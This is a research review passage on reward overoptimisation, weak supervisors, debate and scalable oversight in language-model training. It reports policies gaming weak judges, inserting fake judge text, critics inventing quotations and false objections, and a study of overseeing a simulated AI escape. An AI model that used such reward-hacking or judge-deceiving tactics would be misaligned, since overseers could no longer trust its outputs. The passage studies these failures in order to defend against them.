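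This trade-off does not show what causes the losses, because a policy that stays closer to its starting point has had less chance to find exploits, and its training has also interfered less with its other skills.

Averaging only part of the network was more informative. When Lin and colleagues averaged just the first eight of the 26 layers and left the rest as trained, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose. If the policy had lost those skills by moving to answers that the reward model overrated, restoring them should have lowered the reward. At least some of the skill loss therefore seems to have brought no gain in reward, as one would expect from neglect. The training prompts are also consistent with neglect, since they were conversations and not translation exercises, although a habit learned in conversation could have carried over to translation.

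Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to features in the lower layers that are useful for many tasks. The two models rely on partly different features, so a mixture can use more of them and is less likely to fail when one is missing. Their proof covers only a simplified classifier.

They then used a different mixing ratio for each third of the network, chosen to keep the reward high. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than a reference answer also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, but they show that recovering skills doesn't always lower a chat model's win rate.

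Lin and colleagues tested replay by adding up to four times as much pretraining text as preference-training text. Replay beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that the sample, well under 1% of the pretraining data, contained too little text relevant to some skills. A skill that replay fails to restore may therefore still have been lost through neglect.

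### Five small reward models instead of one

Weight averaging partly undoes all the effects of training, good and bad, while an ensemble of reward models targets errors in the reward more narrowly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against groups of five reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. The models in each group had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

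The team tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$. One was the mean, $\bar R$, and another was the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

Suppose all five models give a sound answer a score of 1. Four of them give a flawed answer 0.5, but the fifth gives it 4. The flawed answer has the higher mean, 1.2, so a policy trained on the mean would learn to produce it. Using the lowest score instead would reduce its reward to 0.5, and the penalty for disagreement, with $\lambda = 0.5$, would reduce it to 0.22. The sound answer would still score 1 under either rule, so both would favour it.

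Coste and colleagues made the task more realistic by reversing a quarter of the preference labels. With reward models of 44 million parameters, best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers gave a gold score about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single model. As the number of answers grew, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. The policy was about 30 times the size of each reward model and six times the size of all five together.

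With PPO, those two rules delayed overoptimisation but did not stop it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it, with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles also helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so their benefit adds to that of a larger reward model.

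An ensemble can correct one member's mistake, but it cannot supply a skill missing from the preference data, because all its members learn from the same comparisons. If replacing one reward model with five restores a skill, exploitation is a more likely cause of the loss than neglect. Coste and colleagues measured only an overall gold score, so nobody can yet apply this test to the skills their policies gained or lost.

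If the ensemble fails, the cause is still unknown, because its members may share the same error. In the example above, if all five models gave the flawed answer 1.2, they would all agree and every rule would favour it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show how common such shared errors are in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

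Pretraining the reward models separately made the ensemble members more independent. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger evaluator model preferred the best-of-n choice to the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with five that did not. During reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores fell most often with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, they fell only when the members were of the smallest size. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and evaluation with a PaLM 2 model that was not trained on those data showed more overoptimisation.

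Several habits became more common whether the policy was trained with any single member of the ensemble or with the whole ensemble. A 770-million-parameter summarisation policy came to write summaries twice as long as before and copied much more from the source. A small PaLM 2 policy trained for helpfulness formatted about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the preferred answers in the human data were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but can all extend the same trend too far on answers unlike anything in their data.

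Another of their examples looks more like neglect. They trained a policy to write summaries that the source text fully supports, using reward models that checked only for this. The summaries became shorter and left out most of their numbers, yet all the reward models scored them highly. Those scores may have been correct, since vague summaries are often fully supported. The reward didn't measure how informative the summaries were, and adding more reward models of the same kind would not change that.

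### Retraining the reward model

Fresh labels can correct even an error that every reward model shares, provided the labelled answers include answers that exploit it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of relabelling and retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, for each of 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the latest policy's answers. The team then trained a new reward model before training the policy again.

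Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each round worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation always remained. Training on only the newest comparisons worked less well, which matches the toy experiment, where a small reward network succeeded only when it kept all its old data.

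Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy instead of restarting. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Earlier training had left the policy giving much the same answer every time, so a better reward model had few alternatives to reward. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's policy and the policy that round had started from gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

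This makes remedies harder to use as tests. The policy had exploited its reward model, yet correcting the reward model did not restore the policy's quality. A developer who tried to repair a damaged policy this way and saw no recovery might wrongly conclude that exploitation was not the cause. The result is much easier to interpret if the developer restarts training from the beginning with the corrected reward model, as Wolf and colleagues did in their most successful version.

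### Stopping when the policy stops learning

A developer who can't correct the reward model could still stop training before the policy gets much worse. The reward usually keeps rising, so it doesn't help the developer choose when to stop. The medical and science experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggest a different signal, which requires no judge.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the grading criteria $C$ into the policy's own prompt and drew ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same policy would have found those answers without the criteria. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average difference per token:

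$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,C)}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A value of −0.1 means that the typical token is about 10% less likely without the criteria. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the criteria ask for. If training teaches it to fool the verifier instead, its ordinary answers stop becoming more like the ones it writes with the criteria in view.

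In four runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gap correlated with the reference panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it always peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the gap and the panel's score both peaked around the middle of training, while the verifier's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The gap also worked as a signal for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each setup had only one training run, so it isn't clear how often the signal would fail.

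It can detect only failures to meet the stated criteria. With the strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges who didn't use the criteria preferred the original policy's answers.

The same experiments come close to a gold reward test, because the two verifiers used identical prompts and criteria. The overall quality of the medical answers, judged on a seven-point scale without the criteria, fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. For science answers, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If the strong verifier had made no mistakes, the decline under it would come from qualities that the criteria omit, and the additional decline under the weak verifier would come from exploitation. On that assumption, exploitation caused 58% of the decline under the weak verifier in medicine and 81% in science. The strong verifier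 did make some mistakes, so the true shares are probably higher.

### Skills that only look lost

Before looking for the cause of a loss, a developer should check that the skill is really gone. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools over several turns of a conversation. The training used GRPO with a reward for completing the whole task, and no reward model. The model's score on the tool-use benchmark fell from an already low 3.5% to zero.

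The immediate cause was a handful of *control tokens*, markers that the surrounding software uses to detect where a tool call begins or the model's turn ends. Training made these tokens increasingly likely until the model produced almost nothing else. It would open a tool call and immediately end its turn. When the team tested it on unfamiliar tools with a different call format, most of its ability returned.

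| Model | Unfamiliar tools, format used in training | Unfamiliar tools, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| After GRPO | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 0.0 |

Results in the training format alone suggest that reinforcement learning destroyed the skill and supervised training mostly preserved it, but results in the new format suggest the reverse. The surviving ability was limited to simpler tasks, because the model scored zero on multi-turn conversations in the new format even before training.

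Hao and colleagues prevented the collapse by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised examples. The best version also trained the model on written critiques of its mistakes, and raised the benchmark score to 25.8%. Supervised examples can reteach a skill the model had forgotten, but they can also correct an output format that was hiding a skill it still had. Recovery through replaying such examples is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems.

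Length limits can also make a skill look lost when it is not. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model either on its own solutions to mathematics problems or on those of a 120-billion-parameter model. The larger model's solutions helped most, but they also taught the student a wordier style, and the share of its answers that hit a fixed length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The test counted unfinished answers as wrong, so this training appeared to cause the largest loss of skill. The experiment had no reward model, but training against one often changes answer length too.

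Chance also creates apparent losses. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 problems, taking its most probable answer each time. It seemed to lose nine problems and gain six. Most of these changes came from how the server groups requests, which slightly alters the calculations. When they instead estimated a success rate for each problem from 128 answers, the model appeared to lose one problem and gain none.

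Some losses were real even by this stricter measure. On 1,163 problems chosen near the limit of the model's ability, the model failed 106 that it had previously solved after it was trained on its own correct solutions. An untrained model given the same tests typically failed eight that it had previously solved. The same training run raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. Xu and colleagues recommend testing an untrained copy alongside every trained model and recording how many answers hit the length limit. These precautions would improve most comparisons of benchmark scores before and after RLHF.

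### InstructGPT, weak arithmetic judges and confident answers

InstructGPT's loss of translation skill looks mostly like neglect. Mixing pretraining text into the training repaired most of the damage, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before, so worse translation apparently wasn't necessary for their approval. Lin and colleagues saw the same skill decline in a policy trained on conversations. To settle the matter, someone would have to use the 6-billion-parameter reward model to score translations from before and after PPO.

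The cause of the fall in reading comprehension scores is still unclear. Adding pretraining text restored those scores too, but it may have done so by bringing back short answers, which the benchmarks' scoring favours. Rescoring the old answers with a method that accepts full sentences would show how much reading ability the policy had lost. The published benchmark results all come from the 6-billion-parameter reward model, so they don't show whether a larger one would have prevented any of these losses.

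The collapse in arithmetic under Wang's weakest judges is a clear case of exploitation. The judges accepted more and more wrong answers, and the smaller policy kept nearly all of its accuracy when the answer key replaced them. NVIDIA saw a smaller loss in mathematics, which the developers avoided by no longer grading mathematics prompts with the reward model. This fits the same explanation, though a 2% change could partly be noise.

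Wang's results don't show whether the policies could still do arithmetic. A different prompt or a few training steps with the answer key might restore some of their accuracy. If accuracy returned almost at once, the policy had probably only stopped using the skill.

The hardest case to classify is the hypothetical reward model that scores confident answers (50% correct) higher than equally common hedged ones (80% correct). Best-of-n would lower accuracy from 65% to 57.5% when sampling two answers and to about 52% when sampling four, because it picks a confident answer whenever there is one. That looks like exploitation, but the reward model's scores might correctly reflect what people want. A larger reward model would learn the same preference from the same data. A gold reward for correctness would raise accuracy whether or not this is exploitation, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

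A developer could tell exploitation from neglect by showing the raters the same pairs of answers again, this time saying which answers are correct. If the raters switched to the correct but hedged answers, the policy had exploited their mistake. If they still chose the confident ones, training had only neglected accuracy.

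## What this means for weak supervisors of stronger models

Some plans for supervising very capable AI systems rely on a weaker supervisor, either a person or an older model, to train a stronger model. Researchers have tested two versions. In one, the weak supervisor labels a fixed set of examples and the strong model learns from the labels. In the other, the weak supervisor scores the strong model's own answers during reinforcement learning.

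A weak supervisor's mistakes can do more harm when it scores a policy's answers during training than when it labels a fixed set of answers. Suppose it accepts one in every hundred wrong answers. If it labels a fixed set of wrong answers, 99% of its labels are right, and a strong model trained on them may learn the general pattern without learning the errors. But if a policy trains against the same supervisor on a problem it can't yet solve, all its answers are wrong, so it earns a reward only when the supervisor misjudges one. With GRPO and eight answers per group, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.5, and each of the others gets about −0.35. After enough training, the policy may write mostly answers that the supervisor wrongly accepts. Success with fixed labels is therefore weak evidence that the same supervisor could safely score a policy's answers.

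### Learning from fixed weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied fixed labels at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels to make a weak supervisor, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Weak-to-strong generalisation is their term for a strong model becoming better than the weak one that labelled its data. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

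$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% with weak labels and 90% with true ones, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues compare them by pretraining compute, not parameter count, and that compute varied by seven orders of magnitude. Strong models beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different margins.

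| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | PGR with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest strong models | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for the larger strong models |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30% to 40% |

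On the language benchmarks, the most useful addition was a training term that encourages the strong model to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest strong model, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but made no difference to preference prediction.

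Preference prediction is the most relevant task here because it is what a reward model does. Reaching the 30% to 40% in the table required two extra steps. Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. They then stopped the main training when accuracy on the true labels was highest, which they describe as cheating because a real developer with a weak supervisor would not have those labels.

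The strong models did better than their supervisors because they failed to copy some of the supervisors' mistakes, and larger models copied fewer. A model that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Some models began to fit the mistakes during training. When the gap between supervisor and strong model was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the strong model had seen all its training data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that the weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated and the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

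Burns and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a policy. They assumed the goal was accuracy and left open whether such a reward model would still work under reinforcement learning. They also warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas the strong models in this experiment had no particular practice at imitating weaker models.

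### Weakly supervised reward models on unfamiliar data

During training, a policy soon produces answers unlike those its reward model was trained on, so the reward model's accuracy on new kinds of data matters as well. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from a Llama model with 1 billion or a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. They trained on one preference dataset and tested the reward models on others meant to measure the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

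Averaged over all settings, the plain method scored 1.0 percentage point below a strong model trained on true labels when the test came from the same dataset, and 6.4 points below on other datasets. Weak labels caused only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, so most of the gap would have remained even if the strong model had learned from true labels for the same examples. A wider range of training comparisons would have helped more than a better teacher.

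Le and colleagues improved the results by penalising changes to the strong model's internal representations of the answers. The table shows how many points each strong model gained over its weak teacher after training on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

| Strong model | Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Plain | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
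| Llama 8B | With penalty | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |
| Qwen 8B | Plain | −3.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 8B | With penalty | +0.3 | −2.6 | +4.7 |

The penalty usually helped, but in one case it left the strong model worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. PGR would have been a poor way to compare these methods. On one of the harmlessness datasets, the Qwen teacher was about 0.08 points behind the strong model trained on true labels, so a small improvement over the teacher produced PGRs above 1,000%. Le and colleagues also had reward models choose among four answers, with encouraging results, but did not use the reward models for reinforcement learning either.

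Theory offers one explanation of how a strong reward model can learn from a weak one, and of what it might lose. In Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x)$$

Here $x$ stands for a prompt and its answer, and $\theta_k$ is the direction along which quality is measured for task $k$. The weak model encodes this direction for one target task. The strong model is a small neural network with a group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each $\theta_k$ down to an $s$-dimensional subspace but has not identified the direction itself.

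Awano and Suzuki prove that the weak model's scores are enough for the strong model to find the target direction. The number of training steps grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, however many dimensions $x$ has. The weak model's errors limit how precisely the strong model can find the direction. So the supervisor only has to help the strong model pick out something it has nearly learned, rather than teach it the task from nothing.

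The neurons for other tasks also keep their directions, provided that those tasks have enough neurons or contribute little to the reward. In a simulation with two tasks, the neurons for the second task stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own direction. Under ordinary supervised training, they drifted until their alignment with the target task's direction reached about 0.8. However, the two methods differed in their inputs as well as in whether their labels were weak or true. The weak-to-strong method drew its inputs mostly from the target task's subspace, which protects the other neurons, while the supervised method drew them from the whole space.

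The proof covers what the neurons detect but not how much each one contributes to the final score. Awano and Suzuki point out that the weak model gives no signal about the other tasks, so fitting the contributions to its scores would push those for all the other tasks to zero. The strong reward model could then detect a good translation without scoring it any higher, and a policy trained against it could lose the skill because translating well earns no reward. They suggest penalising changes to the contributions, but have not tested this.

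### Transferring what a weak model learned

Another result combines features of both arrangements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME to imitate a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3%. The larger model's score fell to about 50%. The smaller model had improved a great deal through reinforcement learning on checked answers, but imitation passed on its limitations too.

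They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed. For each answer the strong model wrote, they compared the probability that the weak model gave it after that training, $\pi_T$, with the probability from before, $\pi_{T_0}$:

$$\Delta(y\mid x) = \log \pi_T(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{T_0}(y\mid x)$$

$\Delta$ works as a reward because, for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, it equals $r/\beta$ minus a constant for each prompt, where $r$ is the reward that trained the weak model. Training with $\Delta$ raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 63.1% and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 72.5% to 77.6%.

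A weak model can help improve a stronger one that writes its own answers. But the weak model was trained using checked answers, so its signal originated in those checks rather than in a weak judge's opinions. The signal can also become unreliable. Feng and colleagues found that it tracked accuracy only under certain conditions on response length and the KL penalty.

### When the policy overtakes its judge

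Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge and becomes better than the judge at the task. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. (The paper gives no parameter counts.) The judge could solve 66.7% of the competition-style mathematics problems in the validation set. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

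In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution without seeing the correct answer and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge voted and was rewarded with the share of votes against it. A third version used the answer key as the reward, to show what accurate supervision could achieve.

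| Reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. In the baseline, the correlation fell steadily, while the reward kept rising even after accuracy had started to fall. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer.

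Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the baseline policy's peak, whereas Burns and colleagues measure it from the weak model's own accuracy. Measured from the judge's 66.7% accuracy, the baseline recovered about 56% of the gap at its peak and debate about 76%. So even the undefended baseline produced a policy better than its judge for a while, but it was hard to keep the policy at that level, and finding the peak required the answer key.

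The difference between the two peaks is small. It comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the statistical test treats several answers to the same question as independent, which overstates how certain the result is. The decline after the peak matters more. By 30% of the way through training, the baseline policy was inserting fake judge or critic text about 90% of the time, and later almost always. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate did not lead to these tricks, though the policy still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

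Persuading the judge also seems to generalise more easily than solving problems. When the policy trained on the answer key, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller when it trained against the judge, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. With only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline policy exploited the judge sooner.

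### Weaker judges and more aggressive critics

To test debate with a worse judge, the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to depend more on what it read. The baseline policy exploited this judge faster than the normal one. A critic slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, whose performance was already holding up.

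The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the work that the policy's accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. They think debate training will probably lead to exploitation unless developers restrain the players. However, a short limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

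Even with the limit, many critics that were instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to object anyway, because objecting earned the reward. Against the weakened judge, the critics invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters. The developers keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model, so they can tolerate this behavior as long as the answers improve. But the solver and the critic share weights, and nobody tested whether the critic's habits appear when the model does other work.

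Training a critic to be honest was harder than training it to recognise mistakes. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than at convincing a weak judge of the difference.

### Where debate helps and where it doesn't

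Earlier research mostly asked whether debate makes the judge more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, reports that it does when the debaters have trained to win. This doesn't show whether the policy keeps its skills, because the policy's accuracy and the judge's can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment where this happened. A Qwen3 policy with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, trained on easier mathematics problems through debate with a weaker judge. Its solutions became more accurate while its critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

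If a critic makes the judge harsher towards both right and wrong answers, the judge's verdicts get worse, but right answers may still score higher than wrong answers to the same problem. The policy can keep learning from that difference until the critic erases it. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge stayed reliable for longer, which they attribute to their more capable models and harder problems.

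Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested the players separately in 2026 with best-of-n. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, along with critiques and rebuttals, and a weaker 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged them. On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. The obvious cause is exploitation, since best-of-n doesn't train the model and so can't make it forget skills. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points.

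Adding a critic reversed the damage on the programming problems, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques was no better than using an ordinary one. These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a critic with fixed weights was no better than no critic and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. Best-of-n applies less optimization pressure than a long training run, so a fixed critic may be enough until the policy learns to get around it. Arcadia Alignment also raises this possibility, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

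Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also did no training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested whether a judge labels a stronger model's solutions more accurately after reading a critique than after reading only the solver's own defence. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often, according to a review of the transcripts, the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

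| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks for itself, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
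| Programming | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, though the gain for the largest Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking the work. The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict the results, since Gemini 3 Flash was by far the furthest behind its solver and still gained as much as most.

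In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, without a matching rise in the rejection of correct ones. This was the most useful change for training, and almost all of it came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer check in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what it reads.

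Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same team, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge. This suggests that debate will be least useful to the weakest supervisors, who most need help. The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a partial counterexample, since it benefited more from an extra round than the normal judge did.

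### Oversight as a function of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger opponent. They borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which an overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Each model has a general rating and a separate one for each role in each game. A role's rating is assumed to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra ability no longer helps.

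"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models in four games. The overseer had to find the hidden killer in Mafia, judge a debate, detect a fault that another model had planted in a program, or stop an AI in a simulated company from escaping. From the results, the paper estimated that oversight of a system 400 general Elo points stronger than the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for planted faults and 9.4% for the simulated escape. These rates fell further for stronger systems.

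These estimates allow for help from intermediate models, each of which oversees the next one up. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps does not always help. Suppose the system's general rating is 500 points above the overseer's, ratings in the game rise one for one with general ratings, and the overseer's role carries a 200-point advantage. Overseeing the system directly then succeeds 15% of the time. The success rate is 18% with one intermediate model and 16% with two.

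The numbers seem to support the gap account, in which a weak supervisor fails because the policy has moved too far ahead. But the games differ in which side benefits from greater ability. In the main debate test, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. That fits the judge account and Wang's finding that the judge's quality mattered more than its lead over the policy. Stronger models planted faults more successfully, but only because more of their faults worked, not because the working faults were harder to detect.

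Engels and colleagues measured how well models in these games deceive an overseer when prompted to, but did not train any model against its overseer. A model trained with reinforcement learning can find a weakness in its particular judge and exploit it thousands of times, so the 51.7% success rate in debate doesn't estimate how often debate training would work.

### From model judges to human ones

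Kenton and colleagues say their experiment differs in several ways from people overseeing a far more capable AI. Their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, and a larger or less familiar gap might produce different failures. Mathematics problems have a definite answer, so a false argument can at least be disproved. On questions of taste or value, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive but unsound one. They also told the policy to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction, but they call this a mild test compared with a model that has learned to mislead.

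Wen and colleagues found that human judges accepted more wrong answers from policies after they had been trained on a flawed reward, even though the policies had only 7 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues think it is more realistic for each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Their experiment fits that plan better, but errors that people miss could pass from one generation to the next.

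Kenton and colleagues suggest in their post that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Every baseline they ran supports this. But Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on programming for 650 steps against a fixed reward model and saw no decline, so a policy may take longer to find the flaws in a good reward model than some training runs last.

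### Skills the judge never asks about

Debate protects a skill only if the judge's question depends on it. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge whether the final answer was right, and the skill they measured was accuracy on final answers. If the policy had become worse at translating French, neither the critic's task nor the judge's would have tested for it. Debate is a remedy for exploitation, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces neglect.

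A critic might help with some forms of neglect. If the training prompts include translations and the judge's instructions ask about overall quality, a critic could point out a mistranslated clause that the judge would have missed. Elasky and colleagues hope for something similar in science and writing, where a critic could expose a hidden assumption or an inconsistency. But a critic can help only with tasks that appear in the training prompts. Interference can still damage performance on other tasks, and training two roles in the same weights may add to that interference.

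Deciding when to stop training is just as difficult, because the reward doesn't indicate when accuracy starts to fall. Stopping late does less harm with debate, because accuracy stays near its peak, but debate doesn't show where the peak is. The self-internalisation gap can help when there are written criteria to compare against. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking progress with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. That is reasonable, though Liu and colleagues' refusing policy fooled both the judge used in training and the larger one used to measure progress.

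A developer could also mix in some problems with known answers and use them only for monitoring. If tricks that work on a judge carry over easily between questions, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, a policy that starts fooling the judge on questions without known answers may start fooling it on these problems too. The set could also test translation, factual recall and other skills that the reward ignores, to show whether they are getting worse. Nobody has tested how often such a set would reveal exploitation before it did serious damage elsewhere.
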